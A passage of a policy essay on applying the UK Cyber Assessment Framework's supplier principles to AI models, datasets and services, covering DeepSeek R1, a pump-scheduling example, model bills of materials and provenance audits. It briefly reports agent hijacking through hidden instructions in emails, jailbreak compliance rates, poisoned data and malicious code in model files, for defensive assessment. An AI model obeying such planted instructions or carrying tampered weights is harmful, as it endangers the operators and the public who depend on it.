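Suppose an engineer at the water company downloads R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to summarise maintenance reports. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run them. The engineer gets it from Hugging Face, an American website where people share models and datasets. The download is free, and DeepSeek does not know the water company exists. The licence lets anyone use and alter the model and disclaims any warranty.

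DeepSeek made the model and Hugging Face stored it, but neither has promised the water company anything. If the file were a modified copy, a third party, possibly using a pseudonym, would have modified and uploaded it. A4.a must still apply when nobody involved has made the company any promises, because otherwise an operator could avoid the questions about suppliers by getting its software from the least accountable source it could find. It is sensible to treat DeepSeek as the supplier for the questions about ownership and possible subversion, and to accept that no contract will answer the rest. Outcome A4.b is easier to apply, since it concerns the software and has an indicator for open-source products that come without a vendor's promises.

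The water company has no contract with DeepSeek, but once the model file is on the company's own machines, DeepSeek cannot change it, withdraw it or see what employees type into the model. The remaining danger from DeepSeek is whatever the weights already contain.

The Bill would be hard to apply to DeepSeek itself. A regulator would struggle to show that a company supplies an operator directly when the company does not know who has downloaded its file, and would find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no British business. A vendor direction looks more promising, because it would bind the water company. It could apply to goods, services or facilities "provided by another person", which doesn't require a sale. It is less certain that a downloaded file is any of those things, since English courts have hesitated to treat software as goods when it comes without a disc or other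 physical object. A referral scheme based on the value of purchases would not cover a free download.

### A model through a reseller or cloud platform

In January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both began offering R1 on their cloud platforms. A water company that uses R1 through either platform has a contract with a large American company, which runs the weights on its own computers. That supplier can answer nearly every question under A4.a about staff, networks and incidents, but it knows no more than anyone else about what DeepSeek's training put into the weights.

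DeepSeek does no work for the platform and needs no agreement with it beyond the public licence, so it is not a sub-contractor in the usual sense. With a closed model, whose weights the maker does not publish, the platform needs the maker's permission and usually its continuing cooperation. That maker looks much more like a sub-contractor, because it can replace the model with a new version or end the arrangement. The chain may also be longer. A hospital might buy a note-taking program from a small software company. The program sends the text to a cloud platform, which runs a model trained by a third company that the hospital may never have heard of.

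Because the Bill requires direct supply, that company probably could not be designated a critical supplier, even if every hospital in the country depended on its model. Lord Arbuthnot's amendment would close this gap, but regulators would then have to trace dependencies that operators themselves often cannot see.

Resellers also complicate vendor directions, since each direction must specify both a vendor and a product. Ministers who feared that data would flow to China would have little reason to forbid the copy of R1 that Microsoft runs, but harmful behaviour planted in the weights would make that copy as dangerous as DeepSeek's. An order that just named DeepSeek could therefore cover Microsoft's copy needlessly in the first case or miss it in the second.

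### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may distrust an AI supplier for reasons other than foreign ownership. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

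In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority is right that a customer that depends on a model its maker can alter also depends on the maker's future decisions, which may reflect the maker's own views about proper use. But every company that updates its own models has this power, as does any ordinary software company that sends out updates, so it cannot explain why one supplier is a risk and its competitors are not. Anthropic differed from its competitors because it disagreed with the customer about use, and the California court's ruling depended on whether the government was punishing the company for speaking about that disagreement.

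Neither ruling binds anyone in Britain. British ministers could still act against a supplier from a friendly country under the August clauses, which cover national-security risk in general, although the government has said it is chiefly concerned about vendors with ties to hostile states. The case also shows a risk to continuity, because an operator may choose a supplier from an allied country partly to avoid political trouble, only for that country's government to act against the supplier.

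### Judging suppliers by ownership and nationality

The first argument for considering a supplier's nationality is that its home state may be able to force it to act. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An honest company may later have to obey such an order, and examining its current product would not reveal that. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, defended the August powers by saying they let the government act "before a threat materialises". Waiting can be expensive because equipment becomes harder to remove as more systems depend on it. *ITPro* cites a government estimate that a cyber attack on the electricity networks of London and the south-east could cost the economy up to £442 billion over five years.

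This argument is stronger for products whose workings nobody can read, such as AI models. An operator that could check every part of a program would have less need to care who wrote it. Because it can't check a model this way, it has to rely more on what it knows about the maker.

Some MPs wanted to write nationality into the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. One proposed clause would have required ministers to designate risky foreign powers within six months, including states that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had confirmed as having carried out or attempted cyber attacks in Britain in the previous seven years (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another proposal called for a review of the risks from regulated bodies that foreign states own or control (Westminster Brief, 2026). On 16 June 2026 the Commons voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on foreign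 interference and reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, 2026). A public list of countries would at least give every operator the same information at the same time. But it would rule out good products along with bad ones, and diplomacy would probably influence which countries appeared on it.

Secret directions avoid a crude public list, but they make mistakes harder to correct. A vendor cannot rebut evidence it has not seen, and it may not know that a direction exists. The August clauses give it no right of appeal, though if it found out about the decision, it could in principle ask a court to review it. Parliament would see little more, since the annual report would give the number of directions and the kinds of services involved.

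MPs had already raised this problem about the Bill's original, more general power of direction. On 10 February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions even when ministers had redacted them, and the minister said it would. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, after receiving a letter about it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

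A further objection is that a maker's nationality is weak evidence about a particular file. The best public evidence is *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the standards institute NIST. It compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while carrying out a task. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

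These differences are large enough that an operator should not ignore them. CAISI found them by testing particular models, and could not have inferred them from where DeepSeek is based. A company of any nationality that put little effort into safety training would probably produce models with weak resistance to attack. DeepSeek has since released newer models, and the 2025 figures may not apply to them.

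CAISI did find that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did, which is one effect with an obvious link to origin. This would be a serious fault in a model that answers the public's questions about politics, but it would hardly matter in one that summarises reports about pumps.

Britain's experience with Huawei supports the same conclusion. For years, specialists at a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's source code under the supervision of a board led by the NCSC. In its 2019 annual report, the board described serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, so finding them did not settle whether Britain could trust the company.

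A model may not come from a single country. DeepSeek built one published version of R1 by taking Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and training it further on text that R1 had produced. Anyone in any country may train the result again and publish it under a new name. An operator that filters models by the publisher's country would treat these models differently even when nearly all of their weights were the same.

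Nationality should therefore count most when the maker runs the model and can read its inputs, change it or withdraw it at any time. When the operator keeps a fixed copy on its own machines, nationality matters mainly because it affects the chance that someone planted something in the weights before release. CAISI's hijacking and misuse tests do not measure that chance. It is probably higher where a state can compel companies to help it, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much higher.

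## How models, datasets and AI services fall under the principle

CAF 4.0 has no contributing outcome for AI. Two indicators under system security deal with automated decision-making, but an assessor has to work out from A4's general wording where a model or a dataset belongs.

Four parts of the framework could apply. A4.a covers suppliers and the services they provide, and A4.b covers software. A3.a, on asset management, calls for an up-to-date inventory of everything the operator's systems need to run securely, and the NCSC counts data among those assets. Principle B3 protects important data from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion. A component can fall under several of these at once, but the obligations differ depending on which is treated as the main one. B3 mostly obliges an operator to protect a file it already holds, whereas under A4.b the file's supplier must be able to demonstrate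 what went into it.

All four apply only to systems that support the essential function. A model that decides when pumps run is in scope, but a chatbot that answers billing questions normally would not be. The NCSC also allows a sector to adopt its own interpretation of an indicator, so a regulator could settle the harder questions for the operators it oversees.

### A pump-scheduling product

Suppose the water company buys a product that decides when its pumps run. The pumps lift treated water into a hilltop reservoir, from which it flows down to homes. Every hour, a model in the product forecasts how much water customers will use over the next two days. An ordinary program then picks the pumping times with the cheapest electricity that should still keep enough water in the reservoir, and sends the schedule to the control system.

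The vendor built the forecasting model by downloading an open-weight model that a research laboratory had published and tuning it, which means training it further for a particular job. It tuned the model on records of water demand in other towns, which it bought from a data company. The finished product runs on the water company's own servers.

| Component | Where it comes from | Does the water company have a contract with the source? |
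|---|---|---|
| Scheduling program | Vendor | Yes |
| Original model weights | Research laboratory, through a public repository | No |
| The laboratory's training data | Many sources | No |
| Demand records used for tuning | Data company | No, but the vendor does |
| Tuned weights | Vendor | Yes |
| AI software libraries | Open-source projects | No |
| Weather forecasts | Forecasting service, over a network | Yes |
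| Current meter readings | The water company's own meters | Not needed |

A bad forecast could cut off the water supply. Suppose the model predicts that customers will use 2.4 million litres between 4pm and 10pm on a hot day. The reservoir holds 2.8 million, so the program leaves the pumps off during those hours, when electricity is expensive. If customers actually use half a million litres an hour, the reservoir will be empty by about 9.35pm unless someone intervenes.

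### The UK code, the European standard and Ofgem

The closest official guidance is DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the department describes as an addendum to its code for software vendors. The AI Code is voluntary, so "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to follow it. The Code defines a "Developer" as an organisation that creates or adapts a model, and a "System Operator" as one that deploys a model in its own infrastructure. The vendor is a Developer because it tuned the model, and the water company is a System Operator.

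Under Principle 7 of the Code, which covers the supply chain, Developers and System Operators are to follow secure software supply-chain processes for their models and the rest of the system. They are also to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so neither the vendor nor the water company could rely only on the laboratory's published test scores. A System Operator has to tell a model's users before updating it. Under other principles, Developers and System Operators must assess the AI-specific risks of any external component, carry out due diligence on external providers, and keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them.

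The Code lets a System Operator use a poorly documented model if the operator can justify the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds controls and shares the documentation with users. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned and NCSC officials helped review, gives an example similar to the pump scheduler. A vendor finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub. The model has no documentation and its developer cannot supply any, but it raises fewer false alarms than any alternative. The vendor adopts the model and records the comparison. It also scans the file, tests the model against attacks, starts with low-risk cases under close monitoring, and arranges for former members of the model's development team to help with testing.

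This vendor would be following the Code but could still have trouble under A4.b, where even "partially achieved" requires a supplier to demonstrate a limited understanding of composition and provenance. The vendor knows little more than which hub the model came from. An operator therefore cannot treat a supplier's compliance with the AI Code as proof that the supplier meets A4.b.

The Code has since become the basis of a European standard. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It adopted a revised version as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.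 The European standard's supply-chain provisions match the Code's almost word for word.

That deadline applies to standards bodies. Companies can ignore the standard unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A water company could require the standard in its contract with the vendor, but checking compliance would be harder. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing the companion document for assessing conformity. DSIT's web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) includes a commitment to update the Code to match the standard, but by May 2026 it recorded no change.

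Energy companies also have guidance from their regulator, Ofgem. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second version, has appendices on AI supply chains, data and cyber security. It too is voluntary, but Ofgem calls it good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. An earlier draft, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, started from the principle that an organisation cannot outsource responsibility for security, whatever it buys in. Under that draft, companies were to use their purchasing decisions and contracts to influence their suppliers.

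In the same draft, Ofgem described AI as a continuation of earlier digital technology, to which existing good practice and regulation on software, supply chains and data still apply. By that reasoning, an energy company should apply the current A4 to AI rather than wait for a special version. Ofgem does not regulate water, but its argument is not specific to energy. Its position may develop, since it has also asked for views on AI assurance. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, has sent a response.

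### Where each component belongs

| Component | Best reading | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Service (A4.a), with parts of A4.b | Contract terms on data, sub-contractors, model changes and incidents |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Software (A4.b) | Source, exact version, proof that nobody has altered the file, the operator's own test results |
| Model inside a vendor's product | Third-party component of the vendor's software (A4.b) | The vendor's account of which model it used, where it got it and what it changed |
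| Dataset for training or tuning | Data (A3.a and B3) if the operator holds it, component (A4.b) if a supplier used it | Seller, origin, date, checks on the contents |
| Data looked up at run time | Data (A3.a and B3), and also a service (A4.a) if it comes from outside | List of sources, who can edit them, checks on what reaches the model |
| AI software libraries | Software (A4.b) | List of packages and versions, monitoring for new vulnerabilities |
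| Tools an AI agent calls | Software (A4.b) for the connecting program, service (A4.a) for what it connects to | List of tools, what each may do, who can change them |

Software libraries are the easiest case because they are ordinary code, but there are a lot of them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage of building and running an AI system. The projects directly declared 4,664 dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies brought the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Packages that someone else had chosen added nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects.

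A water company would need only a fraction of the 48 projects, since they include software for large-scale training, but even a few libraries are enough to expose it to attack. Early in 2026 attackers compromised a dependency in the build process of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to models, and published a release that stole cloud passwords and keys. The existing A4.b indicators on composition, monitoring and development environments cover this kind of attack well.

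A hosted model fits A4.a because the operator sends data to another company and receives an answer. Most of the evidence is contractual. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, the makers of a chatbot ask their model provider for a contract that covers encryption, separation of customers' data, limits on logging and a ban on training with that data. The provider refuses, so they switch to one that accepts. The guide also recommends at least a month's notice of model changes and a chance to test the new version.

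It is sensible to apply A4.b's indicators on composition and testing to the supplier of a hosted model as well, even though the operator installs nothing. Otherwise, an operator could avoid every question about composition and testing by renting a model instead of downloading it. However, an operator cannot vouch for the integrity of a file it never receives.

A vendor's product may also rely on another company's hosted model, which makes that company a sub-contractor under A4.a. A buyer should therefore ask which model the product uses and where that model runs.

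Data looked up at run time can affect a model's answers without changing its weights. Suppose engineers ask a language model about a faulty pump. The system searches the company's manuals for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so anyone who can edit a manual can influence the answer. B3.a fits this case because it requires the operator to catalogue important data and record who has access to it. The passages are also inputs, and the green column for secure design requires protection against attacks hidden in input content. The weather feed in the pump example also raises an issue under A4.a, since its provider could change the format or forecasting method without telling anyone.

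An AI agent carries out a task by sending requests to other programs, known as tools. A tool usually has a connecting program and a service at the other end. It also has a short plain-text description, which the model uses to work out when and how to use the tool. Altering the description can change what the agent does, so an operator should control changes to it as strictly as changes to code. The agent's permissions fall under principle B2, on access control, which covers automated functions as well as people.

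### Whether weights are software

Model weights could reasonably be treated as data, because a weights file is a long list of numbers that an ordinary program reads, much as it might read a spreadsheet. ETSI defines a machine learning model as a "mathematical construct" that produces predictions from input data. Sotiropoulos notes that the parts lists that vendors issue for their software cover libraries but not models or datasets.

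Several A4.b indicators also fit weights badly. Static analysis, for example, examines code, and a list of weights contains none. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly distinguish "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts, whose behaviour people can work out from the contents, from "trained" artefacts, such as weights, whose behaviour people cannot work out that way.

Treating weights only as data would leave out the main risk A4.b addresses, which is that a product arrives with something wrong inside it. Under A3.a and B3 alone, the water company would list the file, store it safely and control who could change it, but nobody would have to know how the laboratory or the vendor had produced the weights that the forecast depends on.

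A model is therefore better read as software. The code that runs the forecasting model is generic. The weights make it forecast water demand, and with different weights it could forecast hospital admissions. DSIT's guidance also supports this reading. A company that sells models without developing or deploying them will probably fall outside the AI Code, and DSIT directs it to the code for software vendors. Some model files also contain ordinary instructions that run when a program loads them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the discovery of roughly 100 models on Hugging Face in February 2024 that carried malicious code of this kind.

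The case for calling a weights file software gets stronger as the file determines more of what the program does and people become less able to check it by reading it. A table of pump settings also changes what a program does, but it isn't usually called software, and an engineer can read it and see what each setting is for. The same is true of a model with three weights, which could reasonably be considered data.

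Where an indicator fits poorly, operators have reason to look for other evidence, and the NCSC accepts that its indicators may not apply word for word to every organisation. Under the indicator on open-source software, an operator would need to do more testing to gain "sufficient confidence" in an open-weight model than in an open-source library, because outsiders cannot find faults in published weights by reading them.

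### Whether training data is a component

If the water company bought the demand records and tuned the model itself, the records would be its own data and their seller would be its supplier under A4.a. B3 would do little to show that the records were accurate, because storing data safely does not correct figures that were already wrong when the company received them. The closest requirement is in the green column of B3.a, which says the operator must understand the quality, context and limitations of its important data.

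In the example, however, the vendor bought the records and the water company never receives them. They can come under A4.b only if they count as part of the product. An "achieved" assessment requires a supplier to thoroughly understand its software, including third-party components "used in the development of that software". Under this wording, a component does not have to be inside the finished product. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, also stays with the developer, and the SolarWinds intruders did their damage while the software was being compiled.

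The strongest argument against counting the records as components is that a component is normally part of the finished product. We wouldn't call a textbook a component of the programs its readers write. The same indicator requires someone to monitor components for new vulnerabilities throughout the product's life, which seems to make little sense for old meter readings. A large language model is also trained on millions of web pages, whose owners can hardly all be suppliers.

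Monitoring a dataset is useful even after training. In the Code, DSIT warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only then, if at all. Developers must therefore document where they got public data, and should record at least the source and date, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected their data.

LAION-5B is a dataset of about five billion captioned images, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had found child sexual abuse material there in 1,008 cases. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

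The textbook comparison is also weaker than it looks. A reviewer can read a program and judge it without knowing what its author studied. A trained model can't be read this way, so the training data is the last material that a person can read directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly warns that third-party datasets, like pre-trained models, can bring an existing compromise into a system, and says buyers should question vendors with this in mind.

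A dataset is therefore best counted as a component when a developer acquires it as a unit, as the vendor did with the demand records. The individual pages in a large web collection are better listed in the collection's provenance record. An assessor who rejected this reading could still ask about the demand records, because A4.b also covers provenance and those records are part of the model's history.

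### Why ordinary defences fall short

The usual checks may not work on a component even when it has been classified correctly. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the AI supply chain into four layers: acquiring data, training models, combining models with other parts into a running system, and the general infrastructure that supports the other three. They argue that conventional defences are weak because of non-determinism, behavioural coupling and multi-parent lineage.

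Non-determinism means that training the same model twice can produce different weights. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the supplier's file exactly, and a mismatch may reveal tampering. Training involves a huge number of additions, and the computer rounds each result, so the order of the additions affects the total. Working to three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Graphics processors can change the order from one run to the next, and the differences grow over millions of steps. If the water company repeated the vendor's tuning and got a different file, the mismatch would not show whether anyone had tampered with the model.

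Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is too strong for small models. Common training software has settings that fix the order of operations on a given machine, though they usually slow training down. If the vendor used them when tuning a small forecasting model, an auditor with the same equipment, starting weights and data could repeat the work and compare the files. Repeating the laboratory's original training would be much harder. For large models, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps, such as data preparation, in the ordinary way, so that the buyer has to take only the training itself on trust.

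Behavioural coupling means the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways nobody has written down. Package managers can block the installation of two libraries that don't work together, but they have no such check for a model and its input data. Suppose the pump model was trained on readings in litres per second, and a new meter reports cubic metres per hour. The same flow now produces a number 3.6 times larger, and the program keeps producing forecasts. One of the red statements in A4.b concerns updates that often cause new problems, but an operator may not notice a problem that produces no error message.

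The supplier of a hosted model can disrupt these dependencies by changing the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They add that customers could not return to an earlier version, although OpenAI did keep dated versions available for a time. The AI Code recommends that developers offer previews and versioned access. Both give an operator time to test a change, but the supplier still decides when to retire the old version.

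A model can descend from several sources at once (multi-parent lineage). DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 has two parents, Meta's weights and the text that R1 produced. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, and the result inherits from all of them. In the pump scheduler, the tuned weights descend from the laboratory's weights and the data company's records. If the forecasts start to look wrong, someone has to search the histories of both. And if the data company admits that some of its records were false, someone has to find every model trained on them.

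The laboratory does not know that the vendor exists, and the data company may not know what the vendor built with its records. Both may also have reasons to withhold information, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets, breach a data licence or expose them to legal claims. Only the vendor dealt with both sources, so the water company's best chance of learning about either is to require the information in its contract with the vendor.

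## Composition and provenance: what records of a model or dataset can show

Under outcome A4.b, the water company's vendor must know what parts make up its pump-scheduling product (its composition), including the datasets used to build the model, and the history of those parts (their provenance).

A buyer of ordinary software can check much of its composition by examining the product itself. If a program contains Log4j, the code is in the installed files, and a scanner can often find it even if the vendor left it off the parts list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cyber security agency wrote with partners in 13 other countries, suggests using such tools to find unlisted components.

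A model file contains the weights and a description of how they fit together, but not the training data. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training on the readings 2 and 4 minimises the loss

L = (2 − w)² + (4 − w)²

The loss is lowest at w = 3. Training on 1 and 5 would also give 3, so someone who has only the finished weight cannot tell which readings produced it. A large language model has far more weights, but also far more data. Two trillion words and word-pieces take up roughly 8 terabytes, over 500 times the size of a 14-gigabyte weights file. Most training examples leave no trace that anyone could find, although models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the data, and users can sometimes get a model to recite them.

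Finding out what a model is made of mostly means finding out its history, and for that a buyer has to rely on records that somebody else wrote.

### Model cards, datasheets and bills of materials

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document on a model's purpose, test results and limitations. On Hugging Face, the card is the page visitors see when they open a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, in 2018. It covers the data's contents, collection method, intended uses and licence. Both documents are mainly free text for people to read.

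A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that a computer can search, so a company that learns of a flaw in one component can quickly find every product that contains it. The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as software formats and now have fields for models and datasets.

A software bill of materials that meets the minimum for software might still leave out the model. CISA and its partners apply their minimum elements to AI software, but they let the author exclude files that are not code. A vendor that regards weights as data could therefore list every library in the pump scheduler and omit the weights that produce its forecasts.

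In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose members include the NCSC, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list has 50 voluntary elements in seven categories, including 13 for each model and 10 for each dataset. The group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that a list with no mandatory elements cannot serve as a minimum. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different suppliers to fill in consistently. Both criticisms are fair, but an operator can address the first by writing the elements it needs into a contract. The CAF does not mention the list, but the list is the closest thing British operators have to an official set of questions about a model's composition.

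### A sample bill of materials

The table shows a shortened bill of materials for the vendor's forecasting model, with invented entries. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file would almost certainly change the code.

| Field | Entry | Can the water company check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | DemandCast 2.1 | Yes, against its order |
| Hash of the weights file | 9f2c… | Yes, by computing the hash itself |
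| Type and size | Transformer, 200 million weights | Yes, by opening the file |
| Software libraries | 34 packages, with versions | Mostly, by scanning the installed product |
| Base model | OpenSeries 1.0, from a research laboratory | Usually, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Licence of the base model | Apache 2.0 | Yes, by reading the laboratory's licence file |
| Known limitations | Less accurate on public holidays | Partly, by testing the model on its own past data |
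| Base model's training data | Unknown | No |
| Tuning data | Hourly demand in 12 towns, 2019–2024 | No, this rests on the vendor's word |
| Hash of the tuning data | 41be… | Only if the vendor hands over the data |
| Data cleaning | Removed gaps and faulty readings | No, this rests on the vendor's and data company's word |
| Tuning method | Three passes over the data | No, unless it can repeat the tuning exactly |

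The water company can check which base model the vendor used because tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If it downloads the laboratory's file and the vendor's weights are nearly the same, it has strong evidence that one came from the other. This comparison works less well after heavy retraining or after several models have been merged.

If the vendor supplies the tuning data, the water company can check the hash to confirm that it has the file named in the bill. The hash doesn't show that the vendor trained the model on that file, because it would match even if the vendor had used a different one. A signed statement about the training run would help somewhat, depending on who signed it and what they had seen.

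Friedman and Leiserson similarly separate fields that suppliers could fill in now from fields that need more work. They put a dataset's name, version, licence and immediate supplier in the first group. The second group covers its original sources, its country of origin and how it was cleaned and filtered, partly because a company that bought the data may never have known these details. The second group would also be the most useful to a buyer trying to judge whether someone had tampered with the data.

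### How much suppliers write down

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited the records of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong.

Later audits of far more models and datasets suggest that the problem persists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, collected in August 2025. Only 7.1% of the records listed any training dataset, and 29.6% listed a base model. Some of the models with no base model listed will not have had one, but every trained model had training data.

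They then examined datasets and models that were labelled with a permissive licence and used in working applications. Such licences let people reuse a file if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it, but 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Only about 28% of the models trained on datasets with complete notices preserved those notices. These gaps show how easily information gets lost between developers, even when the licence requires them to keep it, though a missing licence file does not make a model dangerous.

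*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested whether the public information about a model is enough to fill in an AI bill of materials. The study ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool produces a CycloneDX bill and scores it out of 100 by weighting the share of fields present in each category, then deducting penalties for important gaps.

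The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how much a buyer could learn about a model, because every bill received all 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and version number, which don't describe the model. In the category for model-card information, worth 30 points, the average was about 6.

| Information | Share of bills that included it |
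|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, although many model cards have a section on it, and Erfan and colleagues accept that how the tool extracted information may have affected the results. The dataset figure is more believable. It is much higher than Jewitt and colleagues' 7.1%, probably largely because Erfan and colleagues excluded models with very few downloads. But an entry counted as present if it named a dataset, even if the name was wrong or the list was incomplete.

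### Tracing a model's ancestors

Records of ancestry matter most when someone finds a fault in a widely used model and everyone who built on it needs to know. Definitions of ancestry differ. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts with another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged. On that definition, DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 descends from Llama but not from R1, even though its training text came from R1. The G7 group's wording also covers models used for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The wider definition is better for security because a model can pass on faults through its text as well as its weights.

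Many developers do not name the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) extracted every model name from the card text of 2,055 derived models with known parents. The correct parent was among the names for 54.3% of the models. The test data left out the card's structured header, which has a field for the base model, so a buyer reading the full card would find the parent somewhat more often.

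A model's ancestry is even harder to trace when several developers have changed it in turn. One may tune a model, a second may merge the result with another, and a third may compress it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that both publishers and reusers of models considered undocumented base models and scattered records the worst obstacles to tracing ancestry. Package managers record software dependencies automatically, but nothing similar forces a model's publisher to name its parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that bills of materials for AI will remain theoretical until researchers can reliably recover the missing information. That is too pessimistic for an operator with a contract, which can ask its vendor directly, but it is reasonable for a model that an engineer has downloaded from an unknown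 publisher.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happens to models after they are publicly flagged as unsafe. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged, for example because the file could run hidden code when loaded. They searched public GitHub code for the models' names and followed declared links to derived models and to applications hosted on Hugging Face.

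| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged sentiment-classification model appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications, and developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format.

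Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

These numbers do not measure how many working systems are at risk. The most frequently mentioned model was a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing, and a repository that mentions a model may belong to a project nobody runs. A company could also check a model by hand before writing any code. However, the true number of derived models is probably much higher than 419, because that count includes only models whose developers declared a parent, and many developers do not.

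A bill of materials helps in such cases only if someone publishes the fault in a form that a computer can match to the bill. For software, this is usually an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions among AI developers on Hugging Face and GitHub. Only 320 of them, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE entry.

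They then read a sample of 753 posts and counted the problems and solutions in each.

| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The definition of a security problem was broad enough to include crashes, and a solution did not always belong to a problem in the same row. Even so, dependencies and data differ markedly. A developer who learns that a library is faulty can usually install a newer version, but often has no equivalent fix when the fault is in the data used to build a model.

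### What official guidance asks of data buyers

The main official advice on buying data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American agency published in May 2025 with the NCSC and other partners. It asks organisations that use other people's data to:

- check the dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, as far as possible, and sign it digitally at that point;
- compare each downloaded item with the hash its publisher supplied, and discard any that do not match;
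- keep the data in a signed database that records every change;
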